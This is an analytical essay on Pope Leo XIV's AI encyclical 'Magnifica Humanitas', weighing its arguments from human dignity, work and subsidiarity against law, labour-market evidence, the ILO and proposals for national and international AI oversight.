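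They can add that somebody has to choose a model's values. A model trained on human writing picks up values from it, and leaving those alone would mean accepting whatever is common on the internet. Researchers have also worked on Leo's question for years. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than discover the one true morality. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on them. That model did about as well in tests of ability as one trained on the company's own principles, and it showed less social bias.

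This shows that developers have considered the matter, but it does not resolve Leo's objection. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave, which makes open discussion possible, but each company decides what to change afterward. The public experiment involved only Americans and did not oblige Anthropic to use the principles in its products.

Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah came close to conceding the point at the launch of the encyclical. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that what character to give a model is a question for the humanities, religion, philosophy and "society at large". He also said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for informed critics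 outside those pressures. Critics can only persuade, however, and Olah did not propose giving anyone outside the company the power to overrule it. Leo's case for oversight is strongest when critics fail to persuade a company.

The Church's position also has a problem, since somebody must write the shared standards. *Magnifica Humanitas* can be read as pluralist, with people of different beliefs working out the standards together. But Steven Umbrello, who co-wrote a book on AI and consciousness, told The Catholic Register that paragraph 107 calls for objective moral values against relativism, and that the Catholic Church holds the fullness of the truth. A Catholic may well believe this, but as a plan for governing AI, it would replace the morality of a few companies with that of one religion, and a Hindu or an atheist could raise Leo's own objection against it.

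### Whether AI understands anything

Leo holds in paragraph 99 that AI imitates understanding without having it. In paragraph 104 he denies that a system which excludes people is merely a tool to be used well, because its makers have built their criteria into it. He also acknowledges that these systems remain partly mysterious to the people who train them, a point Olah noted with approval.

Philosophers have disputed the claim about understanding since long before chatbots existed. In 1980, John Searle defended a similar claim with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. His replies look fluent to people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Functionalists reply that understanding consists in what a whole system can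 do. The man may not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of the system, and a single brain cell does not understand English either.

Olah raised a version of the dispute in the Synod Hall, reporting that his research team had found evidence of introspection and of internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". Zvi, in *RTMH*, calls paragraph 99 the encyclical's central point and reads these remarks as disagreeing with it. That reading is a little too strong, because a state can have some of the effects that fear has in a person, such as making a model avoid something, without the model feeling anything. Olah also said that he did not know what the findings meant. The findings make Leo's confidence harder to justify but do not show that he is wrong.

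Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* gives another argument for distinguishing people from machines. Human beings have bodies, relationships and a conscience, and they cannot have these without vulnerability, failure and death. A model can produce words like a person's without experiencing any of these. This is a good reason to think a chatbot's sympathy differs from a friend's, although it does not settle whether the chatbot understands the conversation.

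Leo's argument for oversight does not depend on whether software can understand. Even if the city's software understood every word of the woman's application, she would still have no reasons, no appeal and nobody to hold responsible. A human official who refused her in the same way would wrong her just as much. The claim about understanding does support the demand that a person should answer for the decision, but a simpler basis for that demand is that a court can order a city or a company, but not a program, to pay compensation.

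The Vatican's idea of dignity also makes the argument less sensitive to progress in AI. The Church does not base human worth on ability, so a machine that outperformed people would not lower it. However, a rule based on membership of the human species would give no dignity to an AI system that could suffer, and people who care about suffering wherever it occurs would find that arbitrary. They could still accept Leo's conclusion about protecting humans and want further rules to protect machines.

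### Accepting the conclusion without the theology

Christians base dignity on the belief that God created human beings in his image. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith nevertheless holds that the principle is "fully recognizable even by reason alone", and it treats the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as common ground. Leo also argues from dignity to human rights in paragraphs 54 to 56.

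People have agreed on rights before without agreeing on their foundation. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a UNESCO inquiry into human rights in the late 1940s, recalled that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why. A lawyer could argue the case of the woman in the example without mentioning God, because the Universal Declaration contains most of what she needs. It declares all human beings equal in dignity and rights, and it includes rights to social security, an adequate standard of living and an effective remedy when a state violates fundamental rights.

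Some secular critics would also drop the word "dignity." The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that in medical ethics the concept adds nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. She is probably right about an adult who wants reasons and a hearing, since respect for persons leads to the same remedy.

The foundations matter more in other cases. A hospital short of intensive care beds might use software that ranks patients by the number of healthy years each is likely to gain. A utilitarian could defend the ranking because it produces the most good from the limited beds. But it would tend to place people with severe disabilities lower, and someone who believes in equal worth regardless of ability has a strong reason to object. People who reject that belief may also reject a rule based on it. The doctrinal office expects such disagreement, and warns that without a basis in what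 a human being is, recognition of dignity would be at the mercy of arbitrary judgments.

Non-believers can therefore accept the case for oversight, and much of what an overseer would require, on the basis of human rights. They need not accept every rule the Church would draw from dignity.

### Dignity at UNESCO and in European law

States have already put dignity into a global text on AI, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the organisation's General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021. The Holy See had a small part in the process, as an observer at the drafting meetings that April and June. According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), about three hundred people from 102 member states and 49 observers attended these meetings. The only other non-member state among the observers was the United States, which had left UNESCO in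 2018.

UNESCO's member states described dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm as a "compass" for judging AI. Their Recommendation lists human rights and human dignity first among its four values, ahead of the environment, diversity and peaceful societies. Its priorities are close to the papal view, and so is some of its reasoning, because it also bases dignity on each person's equal and intrinsic worth. The Recommendation rules out using AI for social scoring, in which an authority rates people's general behaviour and treats them accordingly.

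In a passage further from the Vatican's position, the member states observed that AI can now do things that only living beings, or only humans, could do before. They thought this might in the long term challenge people's special sense of experience and agency, and so raise concerns about human "worth and dignity". In the Church's terms, such a change could harm people's existential dignity by making them feel less valuable, but it could not harm their ontological dignity.

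The greater weakness of UNESCO's Recommendation is legal, because UNESCO recommends that states apply it "on a voluntary basis". A government that lets a city use software to refuse someone benefits, with no appeal, may be ignoring the Recommendation, but that person cannot sue under it.

In Europe, a person without the means for a decent life might be able to sue. Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes human dignity inviolable, and the German constitution has opened with the same principle since 1949. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2010 that dignity, together with the constitution's commitment to a social state, gives people a right to the means for a minimum decent existence, which comes very close to making social dignity an enforceable right.

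The EU's General Data Protection Regulation addresses the lack of an appeal. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A company that relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. National law may authorise other automated decisions, but only with suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on companies that supply systems for assessing creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits, which it classes as high-risk.

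Article 22 provides much of what Leo wants in paragraph 104 without using the word "dignity". Legislators can evidently agree on a remedy without addressing the philosophy behind it.

When European judges rely on dignity, they do not always expect it to mean the same everywhere. In 2004 the Court of Justice let the city of Bonn ban a laser game in which players pretended to kill one another. German authorities thought the game, which was lawful in Britain, offended human dignity, and the Court did not require other member states to share that view. If closely integrated countries can disagree over a game, a worldwide treaty that merely mentioned dignity would leave a great deal to national judges. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which also includes respect for dignity, has the same problem.

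### National law or international oversight

The European examples raise doubts about the last step of Leo's argument. If a good regional or national law can give the woman reasons, an appeal and her benefit, it is not obvious why her dignity requires anything above the state. The Church's own principle of subsidiarity strengthens this objection, because it requires proof that a lower authority cannot do the job.

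National authorities can correct many automated decisions without an international body. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from people on welfare. The scheme assumed that they had earned their yearly income evenly across fortnights, so people with irregular work appeared to owe money they did not. It affected hundreds of thousands of people. Australian courts, journalists and eventually a royal commission exposed it, and the government refunded the money. An international AI agency might have helped to spot the error sooner, but Australia had the legal means to correct it.

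Robodebt also shows a gap in the argument, since a government was responsible. Leo's premises about power concern companies that escape the state, but the people most exposed to automated refusals often depend on the state itself. Where courts are weak or obedient, the government may refuse to pass good national laws. This is the usual reason for having international human rights bodies, and it supports some outside scrutiny of public AI systems even if no foreign company is involved. Article 28 of the Universal Declaration also supports such scrutiny, since it entitles everyone to a social and international order in which their rights can be fully realised.

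Foreign companies are an intermediate case. A state can usually regulate the bank or city that uses a product, even if the vendor is abroad. The EU can also make vendors explain their systems, because few companies want to lose such a large market. A small or poor country that made the same demand might lose the product. Its citizens have the same dignity as Europeans, which is a reason to help such countries or to agree on a minimum standard for all, but neither requires inspectors with worldwide powers.

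The case for going beyond national law is strongest for the general-purpose models that Leo discusses in paragraph 107. A company trains such a model once, in one country, and people in most other countries use it for legal advice, schoolwork and moral questions. A Kenyan regulator has no say in the principles that shaped the model, and if it blocks the model, Kenyans also lose the benefits. Shared standards would give countries like Kenya a say that none of them could get alone. Dignity is a good reason to want those standards, but it does not determine whether a treaty, a network of regulators or a new agency should produce them.

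## The argument from work

Popes were writing about work long before AI became a concern, and states have been making international labour rules since 1919. Unlike the argument from dignity, the argument from work can therefore be compared with an existing institution.

### From the just wage to the priority of labour

In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII traced the misery of industrial workers partly to the loss of the craft guilds. Governments had abolished the guilds in the previous century and nothing had replaced them, which left working men "isolated and helpless" before their employers. He rejected the socialists' remedy, common ownership, and defended private property at length. But he also denied that a contract settles everything an employer owes workers.

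Leo XIII rejected the usual view that a wage is fair if both sides agree to it. He argued that labour is personal, so a man may sell it cheaply or give it away, but that it is also necessary, because a poor man has no other way to stay alive. Someone who takes half a living wage because his children are hungry has not bargained freely and is "the victim of force and injustice". Whatever the contract provides, the wage must be enough to support a worker who lives frugally.

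Leo XIII wanted the law to intervene when nothing else could protect a class of people, and to go no further than was needed to remedy the harm. He discussed long hours, mines and child labour in particular. On wages and hours he preferred boards and workers' associations to government officials, because conditions vary so much between trades and places. He considered unions the most important of these associations, and argued that a state which banned them would contradict its own purpose. His approach follows the principle of subsidiarity, which Pius XI formulated forty years later.

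*Rerum Novarum* contains no proposal for international labour law. Leo XIII supported the idea two years later, in a letter to the Swiss politician Gaspard Decurtins. He reasoned that national laws would protect workers poorly as long as goods made under different rules competed in the same markets.

In *Laborem Exercens*, published ninety years after *Rerum Novarum*, John Paul II (1981) called work "probably the essential key" to the social question, the old name for the conflict over industrial poverty. He observed that popes had first looked for solutions within each nation and later widened their view to the whole world.

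John Paul II's central principle is the priority of labour over capital, which he defined as all the means of production, from natural resources to machines and computers. People made every machine, so capital is largely the result of earlier work, and it remains an instrument of the people who use it. He used the term "economism" for the mistake of valuing labour only for its economic purpose, as if a worker were one more input to buy as cheaply as possible. He also wanted workers to share in owning capital, an idea that others have since extended to data and algorithms.

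An AI model fits much of this description, since developers make it from what millions of people have written and what paid workers have labelled. The claim that labour is always the main cause of production is harder to apply when an AI agent writes a program from a one-line request. John Paul II held that only human beings work, so he would presumably have classed the agent as a tool. The principle then still holds, but a rule about how to treat workers does little for people whom no employer needs to hire.

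He called unemployment an evil in all cases, and especially painful for trained young people who cannot find work. He wanted public authorities to plan so that everyone able to work could do so. He also warned that technology, normally an ally, could become "almost his enemy" when it takes away a worker's satisfaction and responsibility, puts him out of work or makes him a slave to the machine.

### What *Magnifica Humanitas* adds

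Leo XIV applies this warning to AI. In paragraph 150 he is concerned with de-skilling and surveillance, which can make a job worse without eliminating it. A warehouse might use software to set each worker's pace, time her breaks and flag her for dismissal if she falls behind. A study that counted only jobs would not measure this harm.

There is some evidence that using AI erodes skills. In a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22 per cent of colonoscopies done without it. The study compared two periods, not randomly assigned groups, so a change in the patients could explain part of the drop.

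In paragraph 152 Leo makes job protection the general rule, which allows exceptions but puts the burden of proof on the employer who wants to replace people. In paragraph 156 he asks for measures to accompany each introduction of automation, which in practice might mean retraining, shorter hours or new posts elsewhere in the firm. Asking for such measures every time is demanding. A bank that replaces 2,000 clerks can reasonably prepare a plan, but a bakery that starts answering email with a chatbot can do little more than talk to its staff, so a legislator would probably need to set a threshold for the requirement.

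Some technologists expect AI to create so much wealth that governments could pay everyone an income. Leo does not think that would be enough (paragraphs 149 and 154). In Catholic teaching, people develop through work and use it to contribute to their families and societies, so money would replace only part of what they lose when they lose their work.

An Austrian study from the early 1930s gives this some support. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went to Marienthal, a village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in their clubs. They were also very poor, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing money.

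A critic could reply that people find purpose outside employment, as many pensioners and stay-at-home parents do. Catholic teaching can accept much of this. John Paul II defined work broadly enough to include unpaid activity, and he supported grants to mothers who look after their children full time. A basic income that let a daughter care for her dying father would fit his view fairly well. The papal objection applies better to a society that gives people an income but doesn't need them to do anything.

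### The evidence on AI and jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit concerned with retraining, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. As Irwin and Brown reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 growth trend to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million.

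White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Roughly 800,000 more white-collar jobs are missing because expected growth did not happen, which fits the researchers' view that firms are failing to hire people rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. The share hardly changed across the economy as a whole.

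The estimate depends heavily on the trend line. If the underlying growth of white-collar work slowed for any reason by about two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, no jobs are missing. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

Finance, information and business services have been losing jobs since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

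The sponsors also have interests in the result. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US began with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A retraining charity has some reason to emphasise displacement, while companies that sell AI have some reason to play it down.

In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used a better design, comparing young and older workers in payroll records and allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in demand. They still found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by well over a tenth relative to less exposed work. This makes interest rates a less convincing explanation, at least for the young.

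Employers give a more positive account. Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders across industries and firm sizes. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13 per cent said it fell, according to Kentucky Chamber Bottom Line's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

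These percentages are shares of firms, not jobs. If 46 small companies each hire two more graduates and 13 large ones each hire fifty fewer, most of these companies have increased graduate hiring, but total graduate hiring has fallen by 558. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* warns pessimists, however, that standard statistics can miss the jobs that new technologies create.

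All of these figures are American, so they do not show how AI is affecting countries that earn money from foreign companies' office work, such as India and the Philippines.

The case for much of what Leo asks for does not depend on mass unemployment. Surveillance harms a worker even if she keeps her job, and a firm can plan retraining however many jobs are lost nationally. The case for protecting jobs as a general rule does depend on the evidence about unemployment, because the drawbacks are easier to justify if people who lose their jobs cannot find others.

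### Whether protecting jobs makes people poorer

Those costs are the economists' main objection. Countries grow richer largely by making the same things with fewer workers, which frees the others to do something else. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. A law that kept them on farms would have preserved their jobs but left the country short of nurses, teachers and engineers.

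Strict dismissal rules also tend to slow hiring, because employers are more careful about taking on people they cannot easily let go. This is a difficulty for paragraph 152. If the Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers are right that the missing workers were never hired, a rule that protects existing jobs would help people who already have one but might make it harder for others to find their first.

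*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, has figures that support both sides. It estimates that over the next decade the American economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, and the growing jobs could pay more on average. But about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation. Only about one in seven workers could move with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

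The reply to the economists is that the people harmed by progress are often not the ones who benefit. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about a quarter less several years later. The benefit to everyone else was slightly cheaper goods. Since the common good is more than the sum of private gains, a higher national income does not by itself justify these workers' losses.

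That is a good argument for helping the workers, but not for keeping the old jobs. Denmark lets firms dismiss people fairly easily, pays generous unemployment benefits and trains people for new work. A government that copied Denmark would meet much of paragraph 156 while departing from paragraph 152.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to go further. As Irwin and Brown describe his proposal, governments would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He argues that workers with several offers can demand better wages and conditions. This addresses the weakness of Leo XIII's hungry labourer, who had only one offer. Sperling's plan protects work without preserving particular jobs, and it is probably the best answer to the economists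 that still respects Leo XIV's doubts about income without work.

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will displace should not stop governments from helping workers now. The argument is sound for training and benefits, which are useful whatever the cause of a job loss, but weaker for restrictions on automation, which would be costly if the displacement never came.

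### Which harms cross borders

The Danish model consists entirely of national policy, but in paragraphs 155 and 163 Leo moves from national labour law to international rules. John Paul II did the same in 1981, when he wrote that states should keep their sovereign rights over labour but also act together "by means of the necessary treaties and agreements". Whether states need to act together depends on the harm in question.

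A single state can regulate most workplace surveillance because the workplace is on its territory. Since 1972, German law has given works councils elected by employees a say over monitoring technology. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Germany did not need an international rule to protect its workers, though such a rule would help workers in countries with weak laws.

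Job protection is harder when firms sell across borders. Suppose a call centre employs 200 people at $40,000 a year each, and an AI system costing $1 million a year could replace 150 of them, saving the firm $5 million a year. If the government requires the firm to retrain those 150 people at $20,000 each, the firm pays $3 million once and still saves $2 million in the first year. A foreign rival without this duty gains only a temporary advantage. If the government forbids the dismissals, the firm gives up $5 million every year, and the rival can use the same saving to undercut its prices until the firm closes.

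A state can therefore probably carry out paragraph 156 alone, but it would need its competitors' cooperation to carry out a strict version of paragraph 152. Hospitals and schools are exceptions, since patients and pupils cannot easily go abroad.

The clearest case for international rules is the hidden labour of people who label data and mine minerals for AI, which Leo describes in paragraphs 173 and 179. Labellers sort images, rate a model's answers or read violent and sexual text to train filters that detect it. In 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Nairobi had labelled such text for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm, Sama, for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

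If Kenya raised the minimum wage for labellers, the work could move within weeks to any country with educated people and an internet connection. John Paul II's concept of the indirect employer is useful here. It covers any person or institution that shapes the terms of work without signing the contract, including the state and, in his account, the multinational companies that force down prices in poor countries. Sama was the Nairobi workers' direct employer. A company in California that sets the price and deadline for their labelling is an indirect employer, and so has a real, though lesser, responsibility for their pay.

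Mining is different because a mine cannot move. Workers in eastern Congo dig for tantalum, a metal used in electronic components, and armed groups have controlled some of the mines. The Congolese state has the right to enforce its labour laws there but often lacks the power. Countries that buy the metal can help. Since 2021 the EU has required larger importers of tantalum and three other minerals to check whether their purchases finance armed conflict.

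### The International Labour Organization

The states that made peace after the First World War founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919, largely because of this kind of competition. The preamble to its constitution repeats the reasoning in Leo XIII's letter that a country failing to adopt humane conditions makes it harder for others to adopt them.

The International Labour Organization has an unusual structure in which each of its 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual conference in Geneva, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Delegates vote individually, so a union delegate can oppose her own government. Adopting a new convention normally takes two annual conferences and requires two thirds of the votes cast. Governments must then submit the convention to their parliaments or other competent authorities, but its specific duties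 bind only the states that choose to ratify it.

States that ratify an ILO convention report regularly on what they have done to apply it, and unions and employers can add comments. A committee of independent legal experts reviews the reports, and a conference committee publicly questions governments about serious cases. Unions can also file complaints. If a government ignores a formal commission of inquiry, the conference can call on other members to act, as it first did in 2000 over forced labour in Myanmar. The ILO cannot fine anyone, and it leaves workplace inspection to national inspectors.

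The ILO has recently used this procedure for work that people find and do through apps and websites. According to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*, the conference decided in 2025 to prepare a convention and a recommendation, and adopted the convention in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (2026) cites a World Bank estimate of 154 to 435 million such workers in 2023, a wide range that suggests governments know little about them.

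Convention No. 193 covers pay, safety, social security, algorithmic management of workers and who counts as an employee, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The last point matters because platforms often treat drivers and couriers as independent contractors, outside most labour law. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) notes that the convention covers self-employed people as well as employees, and The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO* (2026) reports that it extends to the informal economy.

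Some of Leo's hidden workers should benefit from the ILO's convention on platform work. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) lists data work among the activities the convention addresses, so a labeller who gets her tasks through a website could claim its protection if her country ratifies it. A labeller in an outsourcing firm's office might not be covered, because she may work for an ordinary employer rather than through a platform. Tantalum miners fall outside the convention, although older ILO conventions deal with mine safety and child labour.

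For the argument from work, the ILO fits the papal request better than a nuclear-style inspectorate does. It gives unions a vote, which suits a tradition that began by defending them, and it leaves enforcement to national authorities, consistent with subsidiarity. It relies mainly on governments' reports, but unions can comment on these and file complaints. A labeller knows what she earns and a warehouse worker knows when a machine times her breaks, so either can tell a union about the problem without needing a foreign inspector to discover it.

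The ILO's weaknesses would carry over to AI. Neither the United States nor China, home to the leading AI companies, has ratified its two basic conventions on forming unions and bargaining collectively. Many data labellers have no union to represent them. The process is also slow. The platform convention came sixteen years after Uber carried its first passengers in 2010.

The ILO model also doesn't suit Leo's request for a slower pace of development. Workers can complain when an employer breaks labour law, but very few people outside an AI company can see what it is training. A body like the ILO would learn of a forbidden training run only if somebody inside the company reported it.

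## Which decisions belong at the global level, and who should own the technology

In paragraphs 68 to 73 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV applies to AI the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which guides how work is divided between levels of authority. The International Labour Organization divides work in this way, setting rules in Geneva and leaving inspection to its member states. Leo XIV also asks who should own the technology, since whoever owns the data and the computers can make many decisions before a regulator learns of them.

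### Subsidiarity in *Quadragesimo Anno*

Pius XI formulated the principle in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), his encyclical for the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Like Leo XIII, he regretted the loss of the guilds and similar associations. He wrote that their loss had left "virtually only individuals and the State", and that the state could not cope with all the work it had taken over from them.

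Paragraph 79 concedes that, because conditions have changed, only large associations can now do many things that small ones once did. Pius's rule is that it is "gravely wrong" to take from individuals what they can accomplish by themselves and give it to the community, and an injustice to assign to a "greater and higher association" what lesser ones can do. He reasons that social activity exists to help the members of society and should "never destroy and absorb them". The word subsidiarity comes from *subsidium*, Latin for help.

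In paragraph 80 he says that a state that leaves lesser matters to smaller groups will be better at the tasks that belong to it "because it alone can do them", which he lists as "directing, watching, urging, restraining". A government can therefore fail by absorbing a lower body, for example by taking over a village choir, or by neglecting its own task, for example by letting a factory poison a river that runs through twenty villages and arguing that each village looks after its own water. In 1991 John Paul II made the duty to help explicit, writing that a higher community should support a lower one in case of need.

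Pius also wanted nations to cooperate in economic life through "wisely conceived pacts and institutions" (paragraph 89). Popes since 1963 have gone further and called for a world public authority.

Modern summaries of subsidiarity differ slightly. Kammer (2013), in *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, bases it on human dignity and wants people to solve problems as close as possible to those affected. The National Catholic Reporter would give decisions to the people most affected by them. CAPP-USA, a Catholic foundation, prefers "the lowest competent level", which may be local, national or international. All three would leave a town library to the town, but they can lead to different answers for a frontier AI model, because the lowest level competent to inspect it may be an office in California, while the people it affects live all over the world.

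### Companies as the highest level

In paragraph 71 Leo writes that the highest level in the digital revolution consists of large economic and technological actors with "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life", not the State. Front Porch Republic's *Subsidiarity* (2026) points out that in earlier social teaching the highest-level bodies were almost always governing authorities. The Acton Institute, a free-market religious think tank, makes the same observation and calls the change the first in centuries.

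The complaint about private power is older than that suggests. Pius XI described a "despotic economic dictatorship" of financiers who controlled credit so completely that "no one can breathe against their will". He thought they had made the state a slave, and he wanted public authority to control them. In paragraph 114 he even accepted that the state should own certain kinds of property, because they carry too much power for private hands. Leo's new step is to treat the companies themselves as a higher level, with the corresponding duties.

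Leo says that companies which set the terms of access, visibility and economic opportunity should not impose them "from above in an opaque and unilateral manner". In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a popular model, from ChatGPT on the day it released the successor, then restored it for paying users within days because many users complained. Under paragraph 71, a company in OpenAI's position would owe its users notice, reasons and some say beforehand. If the company refuses, the state has grounds to step in, much as it would to protect a town from an overbearing province.

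*The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, disputes this use of subsidiarity. ITIF argues that the Church has traditionally used the principle to limit the state, and that private arrangements generally fit it better than regulation does. ITIF also denies that AI has monopolies, arguing that newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek do well against Google and Meta, that several companies compete in cloud computing, and that Amazon and AMD are challenging Nvidia in chips.

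ITIF is right about the tradition's main use, but Pius's 1931 wording is broader, because a "greater and higher association" can be a company. ITIF also presents him as admiring economies in which firms enjoy "a certain monopoly privilege". In the passage it quotes, the privilege belongs to state-approved syndicates of workers or employers, in a system that closely matches Mussolini's Italy. Pius then reports fears that the state there was "substituting itself for free activity".

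Competition among AI suppliers protects buyers, but it may do nothing for people who have the technology chosen for them. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another in a minute, and a company is hardly a governing level if its customers can leave. A job applicant, however, does not choose the software that ranks her, and a pupil does not choose the AI tutor his school has bought.

The description of companies as the highest level also fits some countries better than others. The Martens Centre's *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a few private *and state* actors control the data, infrastructure and computing power. Where a government owns the computers or can give the firms orders, citizens need the older protection against the state at least as much as protection against companies.

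### A test and four cases

Neither pope left a checklist, but their texts support three questions about any decision on AI:

1. Can a lower level do the job, if necessary with help?
2. Does the harm cross borders?
3. Would a higher level leave room for the people affected to take part?

School districts are well placed to make decisions about AI tutors, because teachers and parents know the children and a bad lesson in one district does no harm in the next. The National Catholic Reporter uses American schools as its example of split responsibility, in which the federal government issues guidelines on assessment and states and cities control much of the rest. But districts often lack the means to judge the product. The Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. Within about three months, the start-up behind it had furloughed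 most of its staff, and prosecutors later charged its founder with defrauding investors.

A state education department could test such products and publish the results, while leaving the choice to the districts. An international body can usefully collect research on what helps children learn, but a global rule on which tutor to use, or how to use it, would be the kind of absorption that Pius condemned. If the vendor counts as a higher level, it too has duties: it should let teachers see and change what the tutor teaches, and let the district take its pupils' records elsewhere.

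Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report does not prove a breach, and inspectors cannot easily tell who is breaking the law.

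The city has the legal power to act but not the means. Under subsidiarity, help should come from the next level up, in this case a state or national regulator that can demand records. The harm falls mostly in one labour market, but the vendor may sell the same tool in fifty countries, and a shared technical standard for audits would save each country from inventing its own. A global body doesn't need to approve the software, and national law can more easily give applicants an appeal and unions a say than a global body could.

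Oversight of AI models that could help someone make a pathogen belongs above the national level. A government can test the models on its territory and make companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders, but it cannot protect its people from a model that someone releases abroad, because viruses and model weights both cross borders. One careless country could undo the precautions of all the others.

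Smallpox provides a precedent. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, governments confined the known remaining stocks of the virus to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Each country runs its own laboratory, while the WHO inspects both and its expert committee reviews proposed research. Under a similar arrangement for AI, an international committee would set a worldwide limit on how much biological help a released model may give, and national institutes would test the models. Public participation would have to be narrow, since publishing test details could be dangerous. Countries without AI companies could still appoint scientists to the committee.

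Governments below the global level have already begun to act on the training of frontier models. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. Decisions about a data centre's effects on the local water supply and power grid belong to the county, even when decisions about the model inside it belong at a higher level.

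Neither the United States nor China has much reason to impose burdensome measures such as a delay alone. Pius's principle still applies to such measures, although he wrote about what lower bodies *can* do, and a strict reader could conclude that a state which is merely unwilling should be left alone. A state that can slow down only by handing the lead to a rival is in much the same position as one village trying to clean the river. Agreement on the limits therefore belongs at the international level, although licensing could stay with national regulators. How to inspect a training run is a separate technical problem.

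Participation is the weak point here, since Washington and Beijing could agree on the limits without consulting anyone else.

### Whether the principle is too elastic

People with opposing programmes all appeal to subsidiarity. An article in Mises Wire, a libertarian publication, calls it the only coherent response to concentrated power and looks to families and communities for the remedy. It blames central banks for favouring large companies and argues that Leo has mistaken a threat for a solution. CAPP-USA warns that sweeping government regulation could centralise decisions even further, but it accepts a role for the international level. Leo uses the same principle to argue for shared international rules.

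The European Union has used subsidiarity to help decide which laws belong at the EU level. The principle has been in its treaties since the 1990s, and since 2009 national parliaments have been able to make the European Commission reconsider a proposal if their objections carry a third of their allotted votes. They reached that threshold three times in the first decade. The Commission withdrew one proposal, on the right to strike, while denying that it breached subsidiarity, and kept the other two. The EU's Court of Justice has never struck down a law solely for breaching subsidiarity.

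That record suggests that courts are unlikely to settle which decisions belong at which level. The principle works better as a rule that puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to move a decision to a higher level. This rule gives different answers in the four cases, so the principle is not empty. But the answers depend on facts that Pius XI's writings can't settle. For example, someone who doubts that a chatbot could ever help make a virus will see no reason for a worldwide limit.

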